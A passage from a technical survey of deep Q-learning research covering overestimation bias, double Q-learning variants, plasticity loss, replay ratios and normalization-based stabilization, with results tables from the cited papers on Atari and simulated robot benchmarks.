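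Nagarajan and his co-workers compared DDQL with a modernized version of the tuned Double DQN on 57 games, with five runs per game. Their setup was more demanding than the one from 2016 because the emulator repeated the previous action instead of the agent's choice a quarter of the time, and the agent always had all 18 actions available.

Double DQN overestimated on every game except Montezuma's Revenge. DDQL usually overestimated too, but by less than Double DQN on 42 of the 57 games. It also learned better on 47 games, judged by the area under the learning curve. DDQL's interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the human-normalized scores over all runs and games, was 31% higher than Double DQN's in relative terms.

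Fewer updates might explain some of this, since errors have less chance to build up. When Nagarajan et al. doubled DDQL's replay ratio on 11 games to match Double DQN's, DDQL's scores fell, but it still overestimated less than Double DQN. They also halved Double DQN's replay ratio on all 57 games, and its scores did not improve. The lower replay ratio therefore helps DDQL but cannot explain all of its advantage.

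### How separate should the two estimates be?

The theory of the double estimator assumes independent errors, and Q-functions that share layers do not have them. Nagarajan and his co-workers tested two variants that share less:

| What the two Q-functions share | IQM relative to Double DQN | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| All layers except the last (DDQL) | 31% higher | Below Double DQN on 42 of 57 games |
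| Only the convolutional layers | 32% higher | Usually below DDQL, often negative |
| Nothing (two separate networks) | 23% higher | Usually the lowest, often negative |

The less the Q-functions shared, the lower the bias. Separate networks often had values that were too low, as the theory of the double estimator allows. But their scores improved less than those of the other variants. The best design also varied from game to game. These are average scores over the last three evaluations of each run, not scores of the best saved network, so they are not comparable with the 2016 results:

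| Game | Double DQN | DDQL | Shared convolutional layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 6,415 | 19,617 | 30,658 | 9,693 |
| Wizard of Wor | 4,204 | 6,142 | 8,681 | 6,672 |
| Breakout | 163 | 234 | 293 | 307 |
| Centipede | 4,942 | 4,993 | 2,623 | 1,875 |
| Venture | 629 | 1,160 | 6 | 0 |
| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,282 | 13,710 | 13,596 |

On Venture, DDQL scored nearly twice as high as Double DQN, while the variants with more separation scored almost nothing. On H.E.R.O., Double DQN scored highest of the four, and scores fell as separation increased.

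DDQL's two Q-functions also share data, because they train on different batches but the same stored transition can appear in batches for both. To separate the data more strictly, Nagarajan and his co-workers split the replay memory in half and assigned each new transition to one half at random. On the 11 test games, this lowered overestimation considerably and brought DDQL's average overestimation close to zero, but DDQL's scores fell slightly. When the two Q-functions also had separate networks, the closest match to van Hasselt's original method, the scores fell sharply.

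One possible reason is that each Q-function then generalizes from only half of the experience. In a table, splitting the data only makes the estimates noisier, but a network also learns from its data how to recognize what is on the screen. Layers shared by the two Q-functions learn this from all the data. Ren and colleagues showed in 2021 that underestimation can also make double Q-learning settle on values that favor a poor policy.

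## Is less overestimation always better?

Double Q-learning lowers value estimates, sometimes below their true values, so it can replace overestimation with underestimation. Which error is worse depends on the task, because the estimates affect which actions the agent tries and therefore what it learns.

### When high or low estimates help

Lan, Pan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small game in *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020). In the first state, the agent can go right, which ends the game, or left, which leads to a second state. Both moves give a reward of 0. The second state has eight actions, each of which ends the game with a random reward within 1 of the same average, μ. Going left is therefore better than going right if μ is positive and worse if it is negative.

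As in the left-or-right task that Döring and colleagues analyzed, Q-learning overestimates the value of the second state because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. If the errors in the eight estimates range from −0.2 to 0.2, Thrun and Schwartz's formula gives an average overestimate of 0.2 × 7/9, or about 0.16. If going left is really worth μ = −0.1, it would then seem to be worth 0.06, and the agent would wrongly prefer it. If μ = 0.1, going left is the correct choice, and the same error only makes it more attractive.

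Lan and colleagues tested both cases with lookup tables and 10% random moves, averaging the results over 5,000 runs. With μ = 0.1, Q-learning found the best policy fastest, while double Q-learning settled on a worse one. With μ = −0.1, both found the best policy, but double Q-learning found it sooner.

The failure at μ = 0.1 is puzzling, because the double estimator has no bias when all actions are equally good. A likely reason is that the agent gathers its own data. If unlucky rewards push the estimate for going left below 0, the agent mostly goes right and rarely gets the data it needs to correct the mistake. An estimate that is too high gets corrected, because the agent keeps going left and sees more rewards.

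### How low estimates can trap an agent

Ren and colleagues found a second way double Q-learning can go wrong, which does not depend on exploration. Their example has two states and γ = 0.99. In the second state, both actions give a reward of 1 and lead back to the same state, so its value is 100. In the first state, the agent can stay, which gives a reward of 1.1 each time and is worth 110 in the long run, or leave for the second state, which gives a reward of 1 and is worth 100 in the long run.

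Ren and colleagues represented imperfect training by adding an independent random error between −1 and 1 to every estimate. The two actions differ by 10, so such small errors should not matter. They do matter while the agent still undervalues the first state:

1. Suppose the agent values both states at 100. The target for staying is 1.1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.1, and the target for leaving is 100.
2. The errors are much larger than this gap of 0.1, so the first set of estimates ranks leaving higher about 45% of the time.
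3. The second set supplies the value of whichever action came out on top. The new value of the first state is therefore 0.55 × 100.1 + 0.45 × 100 on average, or about 100.055.
4. In the next round, the gap is 0.15, and the agent picks staying slightly more often. But the gains shrink from round to round, and the value levels off at 100.162, where the agent stays only 62% of the time.

If the value starts between 100.162 and 101.159, the average update lowers it. It climbs to the correct 110 only if it starts above 101.159. The result therefore depends on the starting value, although in practice random variation may eventually push a low value above 101.159.

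The value of 100.162 is also exactly what an agent that stays 62% of the time would earn. Comparing this agent's predictions with its returns would therefore show no bias, even though it earns about 9% less than the best possible return.

Plain Q-learning does no better in this example. The two actions in the second state tie, so taking the maximum adds 1/3 on average to every target there, and the state's estimated value rises from 100 to 133. Leaving then looks better than staying, which is worth 110, and Q-learning ends up choosing to stay only about 60% of the time.

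Ren and colleagues showed that clipped double Q-learning, which uses the smaller of two estimates, can get stuck in a similar way. To fix this, they calculated a second value estimate from stored experience and used it as a lower limit for the target, which improved scores on a range of Atari games.

### Methods that set the bias

Several methods replace the maximum in the Q-learning target with a less inflated estimate. The table shows each method's estimate of the next state's value, which the agent multiplies by γ and adds to the reward.

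| Method | Value of the next state | Direction of bias | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped double Q-learning | min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) ), with a′ from the policy network | Usually downward | A second value network |
| Maxmin Q-learning | max over a′ of min( Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′) ) | Upward for small N, downward for large N | N value networks |
| Averaged-DQN | max over a′ of the average of Q(s′, a′) over the last K target networks | Upward, but less than DQN | K network runs per target |
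| Randomized ensembled double Q-learning (REDQ) | min of Q(s′, a′) over 2 networks drawn at random from 10, with a′ from the policy network | Slightly downward | Ten value networks and many more updates |
| Weighted Q-learning | Σ w(a′) · Q(s′, a′), where w(a′) is the probability that a′ is the best action | Between the maximum and the double estimator | Many network runs per target |

Fujimoto and colleagues designed clipped double Q-learning for TD3, an agent that controls simulated robots. They considered underestimation much less harmful than overestimation, because the policy avoids actions with low estimates. In the game of Lan and colleagues, this avoidance is a drawback because the agent learns little about the actions it avoids.

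*Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (He and Hou, 2020) shows that if two estimates are right on average and have independent, normally distributed errors, the smaller one is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. In a real agent, training also moves the policy network toward actions that a value network overestimates, which pushes the estimates up. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, He and Hou found that TD3's values were too low overall, while those of its predecessor, which has a single value network, were too high.

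Fujimoto and colleagues also trained TD3 with other targets. The table gives average returns over ten runs:

| Task | Smaller of two estimates (TD3) | One value network | Double DQN target | Two networks, each valuing the other's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 1,092 | 2,446 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,117 | 3,100 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 2,156 | 1,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 10,307 | 9,434 |

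Taking the smaller estimate multiplied the return on Ant by almost five but did not help on HalfCheetah. The Double DQN target did best there, although it barely reduces overestimation in this kind of agent.

The minimum of two estimates equals their average minus half the distance between them. Subtracting a smaller or larger multiple of that distance makes the estimate less or more pessimistic. He and Hou's method does this by mixing the minimum with the average.

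**Maxmin Q-learning.** Lan and colleagues keep N sets of estimates, take the lowest value of each action, and then choose the highest of these. Suppose that *m* actions are equally good and that every estimate has an independent error between −ε and ε. The bias in the target is then

γε(1 − 2t), where t = 1/(1 + 1/N) · 2/(2 + 1/N) · … · m/(m + 1/N)

With N = 1, this is Thrun and Schwartz's formula for Q-learning. For ε = 1, and before discounting, the bias is:

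| Equally good actions | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.33 | −0.07 | −0.42 | −0.67 |
| 4 | +0.60 | +0.19 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| 10 | +0.82 | +0.46 | 0.00 | −0.40 |

The N that removes the bias depends on the number of actions and, in a real task, on how far apart their true values are, so it has to be found by trial and error. If the sets split the data between them, each one is noisier. Lan and colleagues calculate that the lowest estimate then varies less than a single estimate from all the data only when N is at least 8.

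Lan and colleagues tried values of N from 2 to 9 on seven small games and reported the best for each game. Maxmin matched or beat the other methods on all seven. On the two games where they compared different values, a larger N slowed early learning but led to better final scores.

*Averaged-DQN* (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2016) reduces the errors in the value estimates instead of correcting the maximum. Bootstrapping carries errors back along a path, so in a chain of 100 states with γ = 0.99, the variance of the first state's value is about 44 times that of a single error. Averaging the estimates of the last K target networks divides this variance by at least K if the errors of successive networks are unrelated. That assumption is optimistic, because each network starts from the weights of the one before.

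Lan and colleagues point out that averaging a finite number of estimates, as Averaged-DQN does, never completely removes the upward bias. However, Averaged-DQN still trains a single network, so only the target calculation requires more computation.

In Maxmin Q-learning, the number of networks, N, determines both the bias and the variance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*. They train ten value networks toward the same target, which uses the smaller estimate from two networks picked at random. They proved that, if the errors are independent, the average bias depends only on how many networks the minimum is taken over, while adding networks to the ensemble reduces the variance.

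This matters most at a high replay ratio. REDQ updates each of its ten value networks 20 times per step, for a total of 200 updates, compared with two for a standard agent of this type. Chen and colleagues found that Maxmin became unstable on Ant with more than three networks because its negative bias accumulated quickly. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes REDQ as computationally intensive and looks for a way to use fewer networks.

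**Weighted Q-learning** averages the values of all the actions, weighting each by how likely it is to be the best. Cini and colleagues adapted it to deep networks using dropout, which switches off random units. They run the target network many times with different units switched off and count how often each action has the highest value. If left has the highest value in 70% of the runs and an average value of 5, and right has the highest in 30% and an average of 4.6, the weighted value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4.6 = 4.88. The graphics processor can do these runs in parallel, so training takes hardly any longer.

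### A strong agent that barely needed double Q-learning

Hessel and colleagues removed Rainbow's components, including double Q-learning, one at a time and retrained the agent on 57 Atari games. Removing prioritized replay or multi-step returns greatly lowered the median score. Removing double Q-learning changed the median only slightly, raising scores on some games and lowering them on others.

To find out why, Hessel and colleagues compared the agents' predictions with the discounted returns the agents collected. The returns were often above 10, the highest value Rainbow can predict, so the agents underestimated them even without double Q-learning. The researchers suggested that this ceiling counteracts the upward bias, and that double Q-learning might matter more if the agent could predict higher values. They did not test this, and the ceiling limits overestimation less in games where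 the true returns are far below 10. Rainbow's three-step returns probably also reduce the bias.

### How well bias predicts the score

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, compared remedies for overestimation with general techniques for stabilizing neural networks. They trained 64 versions of Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used agent for continuous control, on 14 simulated robot tasks, with ten runs for each setting. The versions combined techniques from three groups:

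- **Overestimation remedies:** clipped double Q-learning and two methods that adjust the degree of pessimism during training.
- **Network regularization:** layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer; spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input; and weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero.
- **Techniques that keep a network able to learn,** such as resetting its weights from time to time.

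The general techniques usually raised scores more than the overestimation remedies did. Layer and spectral normalization even reduced overestimation more than those remedies did. When an agent already used a general technique, adding an overestimation remedy tended to lower its score, though one of the methods that adjust pessimism was an exception on some tasks.

No technique worked best on every task. Clipped double Q-learning helped robots walk and run but clearly hurt performance on object-handling tasks. Layer normalization was essential for controlling a simulated dog but did poorly on the object-handling tasks.

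In most tasks, overestimation was the measure most closely related to the score, and higher overestimation went with lower scores. The two dog tasks had the highest overestimation, but the size of the training gradients predicted their scores better. Nauman and colleagues suspect that overestimation predicts scores well only once more basic training problems are under control. Their correlations cannot show how much of a low score overestimation caused, because many of the techniques changed several measures at once. Resetting the weights, for example, also reduced overestimation.

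Recent Atari results also show only a loose link between less overestimation and better performance. The counts in *Deep Double Q-learning* imply that DDQL learned better than Double DQN on at least five games without reducing the overestimation, and the DDQL variants with the least bias did not score best.

Less overestimation on average doesn't always mean faster learning, partly because the average doesn't show how unevenly the errors are distributed. Chen and colleagues measured this spread on the Ant task in three agents that made 20 updates per step. Standard Soft Actor-Critic had very uneven errors and learned slowest. An agent that averaged ten networks, without taking a minimum, had more even errors and learned faster, although its values were too high on average. REDQ had the most even errors, with values slightly too low, and learned fastest.

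Average bias is therefore a useful warning sign within a task, but a poor way to predict which of two methods will play better. Even the spread of errors that Chen and colleagues measured covers only the actions the agent took. Measuring the errors for rejected actions would require returning to the same state and playing on from it once for every action.

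## Why can a Q-network stop learning as training goes on?

Even with unbiased targets, a Q-network can stop learning because its ability to fit new targets can decline as training goes on, which is called plasticity loss. The network has to keep fitting new targets because they change along with the policy and the target network. An image classifier has an easier task, because the correct label of a picture stays the same throughout training. Plasticity loss can happen while all Q-values stay within the possible range, so tracking the values doesn't reveal it.

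### Measuring the decline

The most direct measure is the error that remains after a network trains on new targets. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, shift each of the network's predictions by a random amount between −1 and 1 and train it for a fixed number of steps to match the shifted values. They define plasticity as the fraction of the initial error that this training removes. Their shifts give an initial mean squared error of about 0.5, so a network that reduces it to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8.

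DQN's last hidden layer turns each state into 512 numbers, called features, and every Q-value is a weighted sum of them. Effective rank measures how varied these features are. To compute it, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect the features of many states in a matrix and find its singular values, which measure how strongly the features use each of 512 independent directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up at least 99% of the total. If the singular values were 90, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it would be 2. When the effective rank is low, the network represents many different states almost identically, so the last layer can hardly give them different Q-values.

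The third measure is the share of dormant neurons. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide a neuron's average output by the average for its layer and call the neuron dormant if the ratio is at most a threshold such as 0.1. A neuron that averages 0.02 in a layer that averages 0.4 scores 0.05 and counts as dormant. DQN's hidden layers set negative results to zero, and a neuron that outputs zero for every input gets no gradient, so its own weights stop changing.

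### The loss of feature rank

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on fixed sets of recorded Atari play. After an initial learning period, the effective rank fell steeply, often to between 20 and 100, and scores generally fell with it. Using four times as much data did not prevent the collapse. It also occurred in agents that gathered their own data, and earlier when they made more updates per step.

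To find the cause, Kumar and his co-workers changed one part of the training at a time. The rank still collapsed when they started each round of fitting with a new random network, and when they estimated the values of a fixed policy. It did not collapse when the network learned from complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets.

One proposed explanation is that gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions, which rely on a few strong directions. In ordinary regression this often helps the network generalize. In Q-learning, each solution supplies the next round's targets, so the loss of rank can compound. If every reward is zero and every state leads back to itself, keeping the old weights would fit the new targets almost perfectly. But gradient descent may instead reach a solution with slightly larger error and lower rank, and the same can happen in the next round. The proofs of this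 effect cover two simplified models of a network, not one like DQN's.

Kumar and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss that keeps the singular values closer together. On recorded data, it improved DQN on all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%. For agents that gathered their own data, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. They acknowledged that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

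*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) examined the link between rank and performance on three collections of recorded data, including Atari. It found that several other factors could account for the link, and that bootstrapping alone could not explain the collapse in rank. So a falling rank alone is not good evidence that an agent is about to fail.

### The replay ratio and overfitting to early data

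The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. DQN's is 0.25, and it trains on each stored transition about eight times. With the same batch size, it would train on each transition about 32 times at a ratio of 1 and 64 times at a ratio of 2. A higher ratio is attractive when experience is hard to collect, as with a real robot, because the agent can learn more from each step.

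However, scores fall once the ratio passes some point. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* compared ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on four Atari games. Alien and Amidar benefited from a ratio of 4, Breakout did best at low ratios, and only Bank Heist kept improving up to 8. As the ratio rose, a few weights in each layer grew out of proportion to the rest, mostly in the layers after the convolutions.

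In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues attributed the problem to overfitting. Early in training the agent has little data, most of it from poor play, and many updates fit the network too closely to that data. The agent then learns less from later experience, so it plays worse and collects worse data.

One experiment used Soft Actor-Critic on a simulated four-legged robot. After collecting 100 transitions, the agent made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million further steps. In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step failed to learn the task. When a new agent with random weights started with the failed agent's replay memory, it learned quickly. The data was therefore good enough to learn from, and the problem was in the failed agent's trained network.

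"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes periodically giving some or all layers new random weights while keeping the replay memory. On Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows just under two hours of play on each of 26 games, resetting only the last layer of SPR, an agent built on Rainbow, raised its interquartile mean from 38.0% to 47.8% of the human level, over 20 runs per game. Resets helped more at higher replay ratios, improving SPR by over 40% at four updates per step and more than doubling Soft Actor-Critic's performance on robot tasks at 32 updates per step.

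The score drops after each reset but can recover within a few thousand steps, because the new layers train on everything in the replay memory. Emptying the memory at each reset made performance much worse.

### Dormant neurons

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons in DQN rises steadily during training, and rises faster at higher replay ratios. To find the cause, they first trained an image classifier. The number of dormant neurons fell over time when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. In Q-learning on recorded data, where only the targets change, the number rose, and it fell when they replaced the targets with fixed random ones. The changing targets are therefore probably the main cause, rather than the changing data.

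Neurons that became dormant mostly stayed that way, and removing them during training did not affect the score. The harm must therefore come from losing what the network could have learned with them. To test this, Sokar and her co-workers trained a DQN agent at a replay ratio of 1, which left many neurons dormant, and then trained its network to copy the outputs of a well-performing agent. A new random network kept improving on this task, while the DQN agent's network got worse.

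ReDo regularly gives each dormant neuron new random input weights and sets its output weights to zero, so the network's predictions hardly change at that moment but the neuron can start learning again. On 17 Atari games, with replay ratios from 0.25 to 2, DQN's score collapsed at the higher ratios without ReDo and improved with it. At a ratio of 1, ReDo also did better than resetting the last hidden layer or using weight decay, which performed about equally well. Recycling randomly chosen neurons, or the most active ones, made performance collapse. These runs lasted 10 million frames, a twentieth of DQN's usual training.

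### Damaged networks or runaway values?

Learning can also fail at high replay ratios because the Q-values grow far too large. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the test of Nikishin and colleagues on a different robot task, with 1,000 transitions and up to 100,000 updates. The Q-values grew enormously, even for the states and actions in the data. An overfitted network would have predicted those values correctly, so overfitting alone cannot explain the failure. The agents eventually learned, but took longer the more updates they had made. Some became stuck with a low feature rank.

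Hussing and colleagues suspect that the growth begins with overestimated values for actions missing from the data, much as in the feedback loop that Achiam and colleagues described in 2019. The optimizer's momentum then carries the resulting large updates further. When they forced the policy to stay close to the stored actions, the values still grew, but much less. Maximization bias alone does not explain the growth, because the agent already used the smaller of two estimates. With 32 updates per step on a simulated humanoid, values diverged at unpredictable times, not only at the start of training.

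To stop the growth, they divided the features by their length:

φ(s, a) → φ(s, a) / ‖φ(s, a)‖

Q is the product of these normalized features and the last layer's weights *w*, so its size cannot exceed the length of *w*. With this change, agents learned immediately after the 100,000 early updates. On a set of 15 robot tasks, normalized agents with 8 updates per step matched the mean and interquartile mean of ordinary agents with resets and 32 updates per step. On simulated dogs, resets without normalization did no better than random play, because a reset helps only if the agent has already collected some useful experience.

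Divergence was only part of the problem. The normalized agents did slightly worse with 32 updates per step than with 8, and adding resets at 32 updates per step gave the best mean result. We can't tell from resets which explanation is right, because new weights remove both dormant neurons and inflated values.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, separated the two symptoms in 612 runs on simulated robots. They deliberately chose a fragile design, large value networks without normalization, and stopped a run when its loss or values exploded. On HalfCheetah with 16 updates per step, more than three-quarters of the neurons in the last hidden layer were dormant, yet the agents kept improving and no run exploded.

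On two other robots, with four updates per step, some runs exploded within 80,000 steps and others with identical settings did not. The table shows how well each measure, taken at step 15,000, predicted which runs would explode. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Walker2d (31 of 64 runs exploded) | Ant (11 of 32 runs exploded) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the Q-values | 0.78 | 0.98 |
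| Fall in effective rank after learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant neurons | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The fall in rank predicted failure about as well as value growth did, but the two occurred together. Where Bu and colleagues could time both, the rank usually began to fall slightly after the values began to rise. Dormant neurons still do some harm, though. Regular resets improved the HalfCheetah agents further, and the agent with resets finished ahead in all six paired comparisons.

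The evidence therefore points to two separate problems. Runaway values cause the sudden failures, while lost capacity more often slows learning. Bordne and Biedenkapp reached a similar view by training Soft Actor-Critic on three robot tasks with random noise added to the observations or actions. Plasticity fell most early in training, but unstable values were the main cause of failure in the hardest noisy settings.

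### How the remedies act

| Remedy | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting layers | Replaces their weights with new random ones | Temporary drops in score, and the agent must keep its old data |
| Recycling neurons | Restarts only the dormant neurons | The agent must identify the right neurons |
| Shrink and perturb | Shrinks the weights toward zero and adds noise | The amounts need tuning |
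| Weight decay | Pulls the weights toward zero at every update | The best strength varies by task, and it can hold down values that should be high |
| Lower learning rate | Makes each update smaller | Many neurons still become dormant |
| Feature normalization | Lets only the last layer set the size of the values | Does not fix poor exploration or a failing policy network |

When Sokar and her co-workers quadrupled DQN's replay ratio to 1, they also tried cutting the learning rate to a quarter. This improved scores, but ReDo with the original learning rate did better. Hussing and colleagues found that weight decay and dropout only partly reduced the divergence.

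Combining remedies does not always help. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments, resets helped more as observation noise increased, but adding layer normalization to resets made results worse at every level of that noise. With noisy actions, adding it improved results. In Bu and colleagues' experiments on Walker2d, 17 of 32 ordinary runs exploded. Layer normalization prevented all explosions, but the median return was lower.

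### Larger networks and longer training

Widening the layers does not solve the problem. When Sokar and her co-workers made DQN's layers two and four times as wide, the share of dormant neurons stayed about the same and scores improved only slightly. Adding layers can make the problem worse. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that deeper value networks had more dormant neurons, lower feature rank and much smaller gradients, and that their scores collapsed.

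Two changes to a recent form of Q-learning without a replay memory together improved its scores on 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 83%. Extra connections carried the output of the convolutional layers directly to every later layer, and a different optimizer adjusted each update to the curvature of the loss. The runs lasted 200 million frames, so this is some of the better evidence for long training, although there were only three runs per game. Because the agent had no replay memory, the result may not carry over fully to high replay ratios.

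ReDo has worked less well in newer networks. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, tested it on a network with normalization and connections that skip layers. In such networks, a small output does not mean that a neuron has stopped learning. On a task with a simulated dog, ReDo missed many neurons that had stopped learning and reset others that were still learning well. The researchers replaced the neuron's output in the dormancy score with the size of its gradient. This worked as well as ReDo in simple networks and better in newer ones.

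Another approach is to remove many of the connections in a large network. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large networks with all their connections had more dormant neurons and collapsing gradients late in training, while sparse networks kept their plasticity. It concluded that plasticity loss no longer limited how large the sparse networks it tested could be.

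*FIRE* (2026) refined resets by reinitializing weights in a way meant to preserve what the network has learned. At high replay ratios, it matched or beat full resets on robot tasks and on three Atari games known for severe plasticity loss. Shrink and perturb was competitive on the robot tasks but did worse on all three Atari games.

The largest gains at high replay ratios came from normalization. In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026) trained C51, an agent that predicts probabilities of returns as Rainbow does, on 26 Atari games with 0.25 to 12 updates per step. The standard agent and one with layer normalization improved up to 2 updates per step, leveled off and then declined. An agent with batch normalization and weights of fixed length kept improving up to 8 updates per step, where its performance averaged over training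 was 11.5 times that of the standard agent at 0.25, and it stayed at that level at 12. This agent also used a learning rate that shrank during training, so normalization may not account for the whole gain. Each run lasted only 5 million frames, a fortieth of the usual length, so the gains may not last through full training.

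## Can deep Q-learning be stable without a target network?

DQN's target network makes training steadier, but its targets miss everything the online network has learned since the last copy. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and recency. Copying the network after every update would turn DQN back into plain Q-learning, which diverged most often on Atari. At the other extreme, *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that linear Q-learning with a permanently frozen target cannot converge exponentially, meaning that its error cannot shrink by a fixed proportion at each step.

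Some recent methods keep the target network and try to reduce the drawbacks of its delayed updates, while others remove it and instead rely on normalizing the Q-network's activations.

### Training where the two networks agree

*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* leaves DQN's targets unchanged but selects which transitions the agent trains on. For each transition it compares the target network's target, which the agent would train on, with the target that the online network would give. If δ⁻ is the gap between the target network's target and the current prediction, and δ is the gap for the online network's target, the transition's score is

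score = |δ| / ( |δ| + |δ − δ⁻| )

The score is simply 1 if both gaps have the same sign and δ⁻ is no larger than δ. Suppose the current prediction is 4 and the online network's target is 5:

| Target network's target | Compared with the online network's target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Identical | 1 |
| 4.5 | Same direction, smaller step | 1 |
| 6 | Same direction, larger step | 0.5 |
| 2 | Opposite direction | 0.25 |

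The agent draws twice as many transitions from the replay memory as it needs and trains on the half with the highest scores. Just after each copy, the two networks are identical and every transition scores 1, so the agent does not neglect the same transitions for long.

The method uses the online network as an estimate of the next target network. In 97.8% of snapshots from four MinAtar games, the next target network's weights were closer to the online network's weights than to the current target network's, and on average the distance was about a third smaller. If an update moves a prediction away from the online network's target, the agent will probably have to reverse that change after the next copy.

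On ten Atari games chosen to represent the full set, Double DQN with this selection rule reached a higher peak score on eight. The median gain was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 99%. The average area under the learning curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.174 to 0.323, with improvements on all ten games. Training took 3.3% longer. Doubling the batch size without selecting transitions gave about the same results as ordinary Double DQN, so the gain did not come from processing more data.

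On MinAtar, the rule also made the copying interval matter less. Making the interval ten times longer lowered DQN's average result by 23% without the rule but by only 2% with it. Choosing the transitions with the largest errors instead, much as prioritized replay does, scored 74% below ordinary DQN. Gains were smaller on simulated robots, where the rule raised Soft Actor-Critic's average area under the curve by 10%.

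The score cannot detect errors that the two networks share. Selecting transitions by agreement also gives the agent an unrepresentative sample of its experience to train on, and no theory guarantees that this is safe.

### How normalization limits runaway values

Layer normalization rescales a layer's outputs separately for each state by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If four neurons output 1, 3, 5 and 7, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalized outputs are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Outputs a hundred times as large would give the same result.

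*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a version of layer normalization that also divides by the square root of the number of neurons. The four outputs become −0.67, −0.22, 0.22 and 0.67, a list whose length (the square root of the sum of its squares) is 1. A Q-value is a weighted sum of such features, so it cannot exceed the length of the last layer's weights. Hussing and colleagues obtained the same kind of limit by dividing the features by their length.

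Normalization also weakens the feedback that causes divergence. In the two-state example, updating A raised B's value twice as much as A's because B's feature was twice as large. If both states have features of length 1, updating the last layer for A cannot raise B's value more than A's. With γ = 0.99, the target then rises by at most 99% as much as the prediction, so the gap between them closes.

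Some instability can remain when many states share the weights, but it has a limit. Take a small change of length 1 in the last layer's weights. Suppose it changes the prediction by *x* and the next state's value by *x′*. The correction from the prediction is proportional to x², and the feedback from the target to γ·x·x′. The net push away from the solution is

γ·x·x′ − x²

With normalized features, *x′* is at most 1, so this is largest when x = γ/2, with a value of γ²/4, or about 0.245. A slightly stronger penalty pulling the last layer's weights toward zero always outweighs it, whichever policy collected the data. The unnormalized two-state example needed a penalty of 0.98.

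The curvature of a nonlinear network is another source of instability. Gallici and colleagues proved that with layer normalization its effect shrinks as the layer gets wider, in proportion to one over the square root of the width. They concluded that training without a target network or replay memory converges, on these assumptions:

- The normalized layer is wide enough. The theorem does not give the width.
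- The network's activation functions are smooth. Setting negative results to zero, as DQN does, is not smooth.
- The loss includes the penalty on the weights.
- The weights stay within fixed bounds, and the step sizes shrink as in Watkins and Dayan's theorem.
- The data come from a fixed distribution, and the target uses the next action of a given policy instead of a maximum.

As in Zhang and colleagues' proof, the penalty can move the solution away from the true values. On Baird's counterexample, a small network with layer normalization and a slight penalty converged. Most of the benefit came from the normalization, and the penalty alone made little difference.

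### Q-learning without a target network or replay memory

Gallici and colleagues built an agent on this idea, the parallelized Q-network (PQN). On Atari it works as follows:

1. The agent plays 128 copies of a game at once for 32 steps each, using ε-greedy exploration. This gives 4,096 transitions.
2. It computes targets for all of them with the current network.
3. It shuffles the transitions into 32 batches and trains on each batch, going through the data twice.
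4. It discards the data and continues playing.

The 128 games are at different points, so each batch contains varied situations, as a batch from a replay memory would. But all the data come from the current policy, while DQN's memory also contains actions chosen by much older policies. PQN is still off-policy, because it explores with random moves.

Its targets are λ-returns, which blend multi-step returns of different lengths. The agent computes them backward from the end of each 32-step stretch:

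R(t) = r(t) + γ · [ λ · R(t+1) + (1 − λ) · max Q(s(t+1), a) ]

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary Q-learning target, and with λ = 1 it uses all the real rewards up to the end of the stretch. Setting λ to 0.65 worked best on Atari, far better than 0.

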